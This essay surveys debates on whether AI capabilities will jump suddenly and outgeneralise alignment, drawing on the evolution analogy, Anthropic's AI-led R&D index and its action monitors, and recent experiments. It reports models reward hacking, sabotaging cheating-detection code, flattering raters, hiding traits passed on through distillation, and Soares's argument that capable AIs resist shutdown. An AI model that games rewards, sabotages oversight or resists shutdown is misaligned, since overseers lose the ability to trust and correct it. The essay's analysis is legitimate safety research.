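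None of these measurements can show whether AI has undergone the change in kind that Byrnes describes. He wrote in his review that publicly available models did not yet have open-ended autonomous learning to any significant degree. A model can gain ten points on an index because its developers gave it better training data or because it worked things out for itself, and the score would be the same either way. To tell which happened, researchers could isolate an AI, like Byrnes's mathematicians, and test whether it knows more after a month without new data.

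## Human evolution as evidence for a sudden gain in capabilities

People who expect a sudden gain in AI capabilities often cite human evolution, because AI has a short record. Natural selection acted on animals for hundreds of millions of years before one species built cities and flew to the Moon. The evolution analogy compares AI training with the natural selection that produced humans. In the analogy, both are outer processes, which select or adjust learners, and the brains or AI models they produce are the inner learners.

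### What an analogy can do

Suppose a woman is thinking of opening a bakery, and her uncle tells her about a cousin whose bakery failed within a year. He may just be illustrating a point he could make without the cousin, such as how quickly rent uses up income. He may be proving that a bakery can fail within a year, which takes only one real case. Or he may be arguing that the woman's bakery will probably fail too, which requires it to resemble the cousin's in whatever caused the failure. If the cousin lost her customers because the council dug up the street for ten months, her failure is poor evidence about a bakery somewhere else.

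People use the evolution analogy in all three ways. In a tweet that a commenter copied under Soares's post, Ronny Fernandez accepts it only as an illustration. He doubts that such analogies convinced the people who use them, and says they aren't what convinced him. He thinks knowing something about agency, or how systems pursue goals, is enough to reach the same conclusions. If he is right, refuting the analogy wouldn't refute the forecast, but the analogy couldn't support the forecast either. Defenders who use it as evidence can't fairly answer criticism by saying it is only an illustration.

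Byrnes allows a little more in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, where he accepts using evolution to illustrate true claims about learning algorithms in general, or to prove that something can happen. But he thinks this category, which includes natural selection, brains and language models, is too broad to be used to predict whether a particular algorithm is likely to behave in a particular way.

### The bent curves

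Soares uses the analogy as evidence when he answers skeptics who doubt that one AI could take over. He says human evolution is the only real example we have of intelligence being developed. Natural selection worked continuously, he argues, yet it produced a species whose machines broke the earlier trends in airspeed, altitude and cargo. People also reached the Moon without first going through many generations of selection against bad rocket engineers.

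Human evolution proves that a steady outer process can produce an inner learner whose abilities then rise far faster than the process could have raised them. The cause of the sharp rise is much less clear. According to Byrnes, people 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but nobody flew a powered aeroplane until 1903. The sharp rise did not come with the arrival of the species, so it must have taken more than a new kind of brain.

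Soares says he usually hears three replies: that natural selection wasn't a very intelligent optimizer, that humans weren't very far above the trend, or that their power came from culture and nothing that arises inside our existing culture can beat it. The long time humans took to build an aeroplane fits the reply about culture best, at least as an explanation of how humans rose.

A commenter on the post makes a different objection, that humanity "is a species, not an individual". A great many humans together outcompeted the other animals, so the commenter concludes that the analogy supports a different forecast, in which a collection of AIs overtakes humanity in a fairly short time. This is a good objection to Soares's use of the example, since he was defending the claim that one AI could pull ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't challenge the claim that capabilities would increase suddenly.

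Soares could answer that the line between an individual and a species is less clear for AI, because a company can run many copies of one model. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Most human groups were smaller than that for most of history. But this answer works only if the copies would act together, and human evolution gives no reason to think they would.

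Another commenter asks whether raising a child is also a "real example of intelligence being developed". If so, there are billions of examples, and in each the learner takes years to become capable. Which example to use depends on how the parts of AI development match those of human development. Byrnes pairs an AI's training with the learning a person does in one lifetime, and the human genome with the program code that sets up the training. Evolution then corresponds at most to developers' automated search for good settings. Pope also thinks learning within a lifetime is the more informative comparison, though he considers being more informative than evolution a very low bar.

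### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Pope accepts that humans took a sharp left turn and tries to explain it. He starts with an ordinary animal species. The animals of one generation learn all their lives, making many billions of small changes to their brains. When they die, everything they learned is lost. The next generation inherits only a slight shift in the species' genes, because some animals had more young than others.

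Humans go through the same cycle with one difference, which is that they pass some of what they have learned to their children through culture. Pope estimates how much this matters. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Pope gives the figure as about 1.2 billion. Evolution makes roughly one update to the species in the same period. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, that still leaves:

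1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He counts one update to a brain as equal to one update to the gene pool, though he thinks brain updates are probably worth more. His inputs are guesses, but the conclusion that culture is faster doesn't depend on them much. The share of brain updates that last would have to fall to about one in a billion before culture advanced as slowly as biological evolution.

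On this account, the human leap didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. Brains improved smoothly as they grew, but for a long time this made little difference because nearly all of each generation's learning was lost. Learning within lifetimes had involved a billion times more optimization than natural selection had, so when culture began to preserve some of the results, humans gained a great deal of capability at once.

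Pope thinks that AI developers have no such reserve, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to run a slow outer search over millions of small ones. Some researchers have tried training on two levels. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner level as in its outer one, far less than a factor of a billion. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level.

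He concedes that developers throw some learning away, since they train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. Suppose each uses ten times as much. All the earlier models together then used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of the computation the newest one uses. Recovering all the lost work would therefore give a company the equivalent of about 11% more computation.

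Pope says a developer would have to do three unusual things together to repeat humans' sudden gain in capabilities: build an inner learner whose training signal leaves out human values, give it about a billion times the optimization power of the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" whose cars sometimes explode because their hubcaps are landmines. Other carmakers can avoid the explosions by not using landmines, and can learn almost nothing else from the clowns.

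He concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, then nobody should mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. This position is stricter than Fernandez's.

### Whether an explained leap is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, replied to Pope in 2023 that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both conditions held. He says people often reason from past cases that differ from the present one and whose causes they understand, and Pope's standard would rule out most or nearly all such arguments. He also argues that if civilization had taken millions of years of steady gains to get this far, it would be crazy not to expect AI to be more gradual too. So the leap that did happen should move people at least slightly toward expecting a sudden gain.

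Maria can put numbers on this. Suppose she settled on her 0.4 for a sudden spread before thinking about human history. She now asks how likely a human leap would be if learning systems like AI tend to gain abilities suddenly, and how likely if they don't. If her answers are 0.9 and 0.6, the leap raises her probability to a half:

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5

If Pope convinces her completely, she will answer 0.9 both times, because preserving learning that used to be lost would have caused the human leap whatever other learning systems do. Her 0.4 then stays the same. If she thinks he is probably right and answers 0.9 and 0.8, it rises only to 0.43. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the leap is some evidence as long as any doubt about the explanation remains. But if the explanation is good, that evidence can be very weak, and Pope's overstatement is small.

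Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's conditions for another leap are too demanding. He argues that an inner learner needn't be created deliberately or receive a billion times the effort, and only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters. On the clown analogy, he says that if carmakers with landmine hubcaps had dominated the market and built the best cars until recently, that would be well worth knowing before trusting carmakers in general.

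### Whether anybody understands the leap

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes the first condition. He considers Pope's history somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals don't lose everything they learn when they die. Many teach their young or let them learn by imitation, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit especially emphasizes mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do it. About 10% of the neurons in certain parts of a monkey's cortex behave this way, which is a large share to devote to copying. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, and monkeys already had the equipment for it, it's odd that such large gains remained unrealized until humans.

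Pope's own arithmetic counts against his argument. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, and a chimpanzee generation also lasts roughly 20 years. If chimpanzees added one millionth of what they learn to a lasting stock of knowledge, their culture would advance about 1,200 times faster than their genes, and people would have noticed by now. So chimpanzees must accumulate almost none of what they learn, even though they pass some of it on.

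A defender of Pope could say that these channels are much weaker than speech, and that a young chimpanzee learns to crack nuts only about as well as its mother. This is plausible, but it changes the explanation, because humans would then have gained a way to keep improving saved knowledge more than a way to save it.

Kulveit suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and competed across many brains, leading to such things as fire, symbolic language and trade. To show why this matters, he imagines a spell that raises a person's fitness by 50% if they repeat exactly the right 128 bits. Our ancestors might have been able to pass 128 bits to their children easily, yet gained nothing for a long time, until one of them found the right string by chance. Their fitness would then have jumped without there having been a stock of lost learning to draw on. Kulveit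 offers this only as an illustration, but he thinks people don't know enough about the human case to exclude something similar, and so can't exclude a similar surprise in AI.

This undermines Pope's certainty but gives little support to Soares's claim. If nobody understands why human capabilities jumped, nobody can say whether the same cause applies to AI, and a single, poorly understood case is weak evidence about how likely another is. Kulveit says he shares Pope's skepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about discontinuity.

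He does disagree with Pope about how much learning AI developers waste. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether the model has retained it. Each chat resembles the life of an animal in Pope's argument, since the model learns things during the chat and keeps none of them afterward.

### Selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation is incomplete. In his view, progress requires three things: new ideas that people pass to one another, a way to select the better ones, and open-ended accumulation, so that new ideas build on the ones that survived. Natural selection has all three in the form of mutation, survival and inheritance, and so does science. Researchers in a healthy field remove mistakes from the textbooks, and the next students start from the improved edition.

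Byrnes says Pope deals only with the supply and transmission of ideas. Humans pass on far more than other animals do, and language models are more like humans in this respect, so Pope expects no similar leap from AI. Byrnes replies that the models of 2025 couldn't select ideas in a way that accumulates. A model may notice during a conversation that an idea makes no sense, but it doesn't then remove the idea from its permanent knowledge, as a person might. Humans still had to do most of the selecting and building. An AI that could do all of it might go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt.

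They also disagree about how an AI could judge its own ideas. Pope says an AI can teach itself if it is better at judging work than at producing good work, because it can then make many attempts and learn from the best. Byrnes agrees, but adds that the judgment itself can improve. Mathematicians develop a better sense of which ideas are promising as they work, even if nobody checks their answers.

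Pope and Byrnes disagree about how far the need for new data would limit an AI. Pope expects that an AI would have to run experiments and gather data to master a new field. Byrnes answers that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own neuroscience research, he often finds that the data he needs is already in existing papers, but nobody has analysed it properly. An AI with good judgment could therefore learn a lot before anyone saw it preparing to run experiments.

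Byrnes's reply damages Pope's argument more than the other two do, because it gives a reason why AI might have an unused reserve after all. That reserve would be everything models could work out from what they already know if they could keep the results. Byrnes also doesn't think the human case was a single release of stored-up learning. He expects the next 100,000 years of human progress to be even more shocking than the last 100,000.

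Even so, the argument relies little on natural selection. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support many detailed conclusions, so he draws instead on what people achieved after their brains had evolved. Their history proves that a learner can advance extremely far without a better brain or an outside teacher. But this took people tens of thousands of years, so it isn't evidence of whether an AI would need a weekend or a decade. Developers might also add the missing abilities a little at a time, in which case the gains would be gradual.

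### AI research by AI

Pope thinks AI could still progress quickly in two ways. In one, AIs seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities, for example by running biological experiments in very quick cycles. In the other, AIs do AI research, and he expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than humans. He thinks either would be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither introduces a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, since humans became so versatile only by extending their knowledge field by field. Developers could study both routes in advance by experimenting on existing systems.

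Mowshowitz doubts that the difference in abruptness would be much comfort. Cultural transmission took tens of thousands of years to transform human life, farming took millennia and industry centuries. If AI research by AI takes a few years and then a few months, he considers that sharp enough. Byrnes distinguishes AI research by AI from the turn he has in mind, because an AI that builds better AIs resembles early humans breeding cleverer children, and people didn't make their progress that way.

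There was little evidence about this route in 2023, but there is some now. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

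Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reaching that level would require an AI to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all by itself.

The rise is steep, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AIs carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. A model might misjudge how much of the work a human did, especially if the human did it in person rather than on Slack.

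A larger problem is that the index measures who does the work and not how fast research advances. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. How much it speeds things up depends on the slower parts of the work, by a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by:

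1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the 26% of tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now take none, the whole job would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Much more depends on the roughly 64% of tasks where Claude only collaborates. If those also became twice as fast and the last 10% stayed the same, the whole job would be about 2.4 times as fast. The index doesn't include these speeds, so its published figures are consistent with either a modest gain or a large one.

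Anthropic has already met this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. The company could remove the bottleneck by letting AIs review the code too, but then fewer people would know what was in it.

Its agents have some supervision, unlike the inner learners in Pope's account of evolution. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them.

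Anthropic's judgments about pace are more cautious than the headline figure. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and doesn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development. The evidence has to come from inside the companies.

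That evidence has sometimes been thin. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Although the respondents may well be right about their own jobs, a few different answers could have changed the result.

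Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an outside measure, has climbed at a steady pace since 2024. If AI research by AI had doubled the pace of progress by September 2026, the index should have climbed much faster. But it covers only released models, and work that Claude led in August may not reach the public until 2027. Progress may also be getting harder, so that the extra research only maintains the old pace.

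The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* lists three futures that Anthropic considers. The trend might stall, efficiency might keep compounding while humans set the direction, or AIs might improve themselves entirely. Anthropic places itself on the second path. Pope expects the upward bend when AIs contribute more than humans, and a company where people still supervise all the work and Claude leads about a quarter of it probably hasn't reached that point. Pope would therefore predict a steady pace so far, as would Soares for the time before a turn.

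## Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Developers could lose the alignment they had even if capabilities keep growing at a steady pace. Maria put the chance of lag at 0.4 if the spread is gradual. People who think the chance is much higher usually rely on the general claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. They often cite human evolution as evidence, but they also have an argument that doesn't depend on that example.

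### Why skill would carry over

Soares says good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, as marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl roll to the bottom. In his view, many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He thinks a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as arithmetic underlies what happens when four people pool their apples and split them between two.

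In Yudkowsky's account, wrong predictions push a learner into the well. A passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes says that when you have a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A carpenter who thinks pine is as strong as oak learns otherwise when the shelf breaks. In training, a bad prediction raises the model's error, and the training process adjusts the model to reduce that error. Yudkowsky says this feedback also repairs bad ways of forming beliefs.

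In some fields, a learner can get this correction without human help. Yudkowsky's list gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. It could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won. Byrnes adds that proof assistants can provide this correction in mathematics, because these programs confirm with certainty whether a formal proof is correct.

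Training can improve a model's skill even when developers make mistakes. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, describes a hypothetical team that means to train a model on weather data but accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will answer questions about rainfall poorly, but the training will still add to its knowledge.

### Why goals might not

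Soares says the well has a "free parameter", which is whatever the AI is trying to achieve. A getaway driver and an ambulance driver need much the same skills, but practising those skills won't give the getaway driver the ambulance driver's goal.

The Goodfire essay illustrates the difference with two flaws a model might pick up in training. One is a habit of guessing that the answer to any logarithm problem starts with a 2. When the model later uses logarithms to model a suspension bridge in a storm, its results will conflict with other information it has, or its code will work badly. It can then trace the error and ignore the habit next time.

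The other flaw comes from training meant to make the model nice. Flattering the people who rate its answers sometimes earns a better score, so the model learns to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. It might notice this about itself, but nothing will go wrong the way the bridge did. Whether it changes depends on what it already values, and it might drop the niceness instead of the flattery.

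The essay considers the reply that a model could want to value whatever its trainers want it to value. It argues that developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. They might not recognise success, because a well-aligned AI wouldn't tell its raters everything they wanted to hear, and so might score worse than one that flattered them. The problem would then be that the model was never aligned, rather than that its alignment failed to generalise.

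Soares also expects a capable system to have reasons to resist the limits that developers put on it. Most goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so accepting shutdown would interfere with them. He thinks such limits will disappear as the system becomes more capable, just as people's early mistakes in arithmetic disappeared as the subject developed.

The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than the rest of the argument. A wrong sum is wrong whatever the person adding wants, but accepting shutdown is a mistake only for a system that wants something shutdown would prevent. If an AI wanted to do what its developers intended, including stopping when told to, greater skill would make it better at that. Nothing pulls a free parameter towards or away from the developers' goals. Soares's argument therefore works only if training leaves the AI's goals at least slightly wrong, and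 the Goodfire essay's point about raters is a good reason to expect this.

### Whether coherent goals arrive as early as scientific skill

The commenter who asked Soares about raising a child also questions his timing. The commenter grants that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals, which includes avoiding shutdown, both have a logical structure, but argues that an AI might come close to mastering the first long before the second. The commenter has the impression that Yudkowsky treats the two structures as basically the same, and compares this to predicting, before the industrial revolution, that people who learned to produce superhuman amounts of energy would soon produce superhuman amounts of matter, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing. They are the same, but making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

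If scientific skill comes first, people could have AIs that do excellent research but don't care whether anyone switches them off. Researchers could then use those AIs to work on alignment before AIs that resist shutdown arrived. The lag claim might still prove true later, but developers would have much better tools.

One reply is that hard research already requires some of the same habits as pursuing a goal. According to Byrnes, Soares has argued elsewhere that an AI that makes discoveries on its own has to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider what it is trying to do. Byrnes is unsure about this and would want to know more about how developers had built the AI. Current training methods give the reply some support. The Goodfire essay notes that training increasingly uses long tasks that leave an AI free to do unexpected things, and a model that gives up halfway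 won't score well. But persisting at a task is not the same as wanting to survive it. A plumber, for example, may refuse to leave until he has found the leak but be happy to go home if the owner cancels the job.

### The case for the opposite ranking

Beren Millidge argues for the opposite of Soares and Yudkowsky's view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His essay was prompted by a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and the main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalises better than the model it judges.

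Millidge gives five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

- Reward models work well even when they are only a small addition to a large model, and developers rarely put serious effort into training them.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it's bad and usually do fine, but uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle.
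- Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one.
- People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it for themselves.

Byrnes argues that if people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things nobody can yet do. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is certainly against anyone making one.

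The small size of reward models is weaker evidence for Millidge's view than it seems. A reward model is often just a thin layer on top of a large model, and uses what the large model has learned. This suggests that judging takes few extra parameters once a system understands the world, but not that the judgment will still work in situations the system doesn't understand. Assuming the worst when unsure is sensible, but it doesn't help when an AI is confidently wrong.

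*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) provides some direct evidence that judgment can extend beyond the problems people have marked. It trained reward models on the easier problems in a set of maths questions (levels 1 to 3), then used them to score attempts at the harder ones (levels 4 and 5). The scores helped models solve the harder problems. This gives some support to Millidge's view, but a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of who marks it, whereas people may wrongly mark an AI's advice as kind when it only seemed kind.

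A commenter on Byrnes's review sees another reason for hope in developers' ability to describe what they want in great detail. Language models have presumably learned from judges' decisions, millions of personal anecdotes and thousands of philosophy books, and developers also write explicit specifications of how a model should behave.

A model can understand people's values without acting on them. A con man, for example, may know exactly what his victim wants and use that knowledge to deceive him. Millidge concludes that AI systems are increasingly likely to understand human values. Soares could accept this and still expect disaster. In a footnote, he says that a model's ability to answer moral questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

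Millidge's argument is still useful, because developers can use an AI's understanding to train its behaviour. He admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the kinds of system he expects. He also warns that a model trained directly against a reward model may find bad answers that score highly, especially if the model is much more powerful than the reward model, as it typically is. So the reward model has to be accurate on both ordinary answers and the answers that a stronger system finds by searching for high scores.

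### Eight techniques and eleven advances

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope lists eight alignment techniques, including human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles. He also lists eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better ways to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. He doesn't expect catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance.

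He does expect some trouble. For example, developers who add a system for looking up documents might have to adjust their human-feedback training, but he thinks ordinary engineering could deal with that. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new architecture might require new methods. One such technique is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do.

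The lists make 88 pairs (8 × 11), and Pope doesn't report testing any of them. His claim that none will interfere badly is quite strong. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of serious interference, the chance of at least one would be 59% (1 − 0.99⁸⁸). One bad pair wouldn't matter much, though, since developers would still have seven other techniques.

A more serious problem is that Pope's eleven advances are mostly ways to train or run models more efficiently. Soares would probably agree that human feedback still works after somebody finds a more efficient way to store numbers. He is worried about an AI that starts to master new sciences, and nothing on the list resembles that. Pope's check also fits Krakovna and her colleagues' version of the lag claim better than Soares's original, because it tests whether developers can reuse a technique on a new model, not whether a model they have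 already trained will stay aligned.

Pope comes closer to Soares's worry when he discusses AIs that keep refining their own training data. He considers this riskier than AIs doing AI research, because it could create feedback loops that lead an AI away from human values. He thinks a model's niceness depends much more on its data than on its architecture. He still finds the risk manageable, since training a model to do something mostly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances. But he says the longer-term effects may be harder to predict.

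He also proposes a simple experiment that researchers could have started immediately. They would pick an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, combine them, and measure whether the technique became less effective. He calls this kind of measurement very important, though he is optimistic about the results.

### How much the system learns without supervision

Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about supervision. Millidge and Pope have in mind an AI that learns from human feedback and can ask when it's unsure. Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind one that keeps discovering things by itself, and so gains options and ways of thinking that nobody considered during training.

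An analogy is a young cook whose employer tastes every dish. If he starts oversalting the soup, she tells him that evening. If she sends him abroad for ten years to invent a new cuisine, he may come back a far better cook whose food she can't stand. The same cook with the same training could support either side's ranking, depending on how often his employer tasted his food.

Optimists can reply that people will stay involved at every step and revise their instructions as new options appear. Byrnes agrees that people used language models this way when he wrote, but he doesn't expect that to last. He also doubts that AI can take over alignment research soon enough. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* suggests that aligned language models could help with such research as they approach human-level capabilities. Byrnes accepts that AI tools might make researchers perhaps 50% more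 productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain would need AIs already capable of open-ended learning on their own, the same AIs the research was supposed to make safe.

Another reply is that an AI's good motives might survive its discoveries. If developers ask it to design a protein, it could be inventive about the protein without reconsidering its goals. Byrnes thinks this isn't safe by default, but isn't hopeless either. He also worries that obedient AIs wouldn't be enough, because people already fund dangerous virus research whose risks he thinks far exceed its benefits. An AI that talked them out of it would need better judgment than the people who trained it, and it couldn't get that judgment just by following their preferences.

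Developers might instead try to build a chosen goal directly into an AI. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction", which he describes as a very mildly optimistic claim. Another option is to give AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accept whatever the AIs come to want, as parents do with children. Byrnes doesn't think current training would produce such AIs by default.

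His account explains why both sides can point to real examples, but which generalises further is still a factual question. Developers decide how much an AI learns without supervision, and they have commercial reasons to allow more, since checking takes time. Anthropic's staff already read very few of the transcripts that its monitoring system flags. A company might therefore move from the conditions Millidge assumes to those Soares assumes without deciding to.

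### What "further" would mean in a test

The word "further" suggests that capabilities and alignment can be measured on the same scale, but they have no common unit. Similarly, if a woman's French gets her through a dinner in Lyon and her patience gets her through a two-hour train delay, we can't tell which of the two went further.

Percentages seem to solve the problem, but they can rank the same results in opposite ways. The numbers below are invented. They describe an AI that completes fewer tasks and is honest less often when the tasks are unfamiliar:

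| Measure | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Share of success kept | Growth in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 90% | 72% | 80% | 2.8 times |
| Behaves honestly | 99% | 95% | 96% | 5 times |

The AI's dishonest behaviour rises from 1% to 5% of tasks, while its incomplete work rises from 10% to 28%. Its honesty generalises further than its skill if we compare how much of the original success rate each keeps (about 96% for honesty and 80% for skill), but less far if we compare how many times the failure rate multiplies (5 for honesty and 2.8 for skill). A customer who wants help with essays might care more about the incomplete work, and a bank more about the dishonesty.

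A fairer test wouldn't require choosing between these scales. Researchers could take unfamiliar tasks that an AI performs competently, measure how often it does something its developers would have forbidden, and compare that rate with the rate on familiar tasks. A higher rate on the unfamiliar tasks would mean that the AI's capabilities had generalised further than its alignment, as the lag claim predicts. Accidents wouldn't count, because an AI that deletes the wrong file by mistake has shown a lack of skill, not necessarily a bad aim.

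The test would also require equal effort to disrupt a model's capabilities and its alignment. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, which means finding a prompt that makes it ignore its rules, and the model usually remains just as good at chemistry afterwards. This doesn't prove that its capabilities are sturdier than its alignment, because people search hard for prompts that make a model break its rules, while hardly anyone searches for prompts that make it worse at chemistry.

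Researchers would also have to repeat the test as the AI became more capable, without adding new alignment training each time. Otherwise, they would learn how well developers patch each model rather than whether alignment generalises. The test would need to include cases where misbehaving helps the AI with its task and the AI can't tell it is being tested.

### What recent experiments show

Experiments so far meet only some of these conditions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

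A comparison model was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training data the user asked for such code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what writing the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

This evidence is mixed for the lag claim. A small amount of narrow training undid good behaviour in unrelated areas, so the model's alignment was fragile. But the researchers trained the model directly to do something harmful, so this wasn't a case of a model losing its alignment after gaining new abilities. The result also suggests that traits like malice can spread widely from a few examples, which makes it harder to claim that only capabilities generalise far. Perhaps good traits can spread in the same way.

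Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Soares's story. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by writing a program that quits early so that the tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on other tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

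The researchers then trained the model with ordinary human feedback on chat conversations. It behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted more independently. This is a small version of what Soares imagined happening at OpenMind.

But they also found a simple remedy. When they changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Soares expects alignment to fail by default, which is less alarming if developers can mostly prevent the failure by changing one line. The experiment doesn't test the harder case, though. The model learned to cheat without a large increase in its general abilities, and its developers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn.

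Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another through distillation, the common practice of training cheaper models on the output of larger ones. In a podcast summary of research by Owain Evans, who worked on *Emergent Misalignment*, Zershaaneh Qureshi warns that removing the visibly bad outputs may not be enough. A trait could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers it, or appear in one student model but not another. Qureshi also describes "persona vectors", patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these patterns, which gives them some control over the behaviour even without a full account of the model's concept of "evil".

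In all this work, people could still recognise a model's bad behaviour when they saw it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, makes the same point about the models of its time. Reviewers sometimes wanted an AI's help to read long transcripts, but nothing in them was fundamentally beyond human oversight. Millidge hopes that models' judgment will generalise further than their skill, and Soares fears that it won't. Both views will get a harder test once models do work that their reviewers can't follow.

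## Human evolution as evidence that alignment fails

The experiments on language models are recent and fairly small. Soares relies more on a much older case, which he calls his central analogy. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but they turned out to want other things. He uses this to support the lag claim. People also cite human evolution as evidence that capabilities will rise suddenly, and an objection to one use may not work against the other.

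### What selection favoured and what people want

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. A woman shares half her genes with a daughter and about a quarter with a nephew. Saving the lives of two nephews therefore adds as much to her fitness as having one more daughter.

Natural selection favoured apes whose habits raised their fitness, though no ape knew what fitness was. As Soares describes it, they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have worked out how either spread their genes. Humans can work it out, but few choose their food on that basis. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation of fitness. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace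 their tastes with a direct pursuit of fitness. Humans carried their capabilities over into modern life but not their alignment with natural selection.

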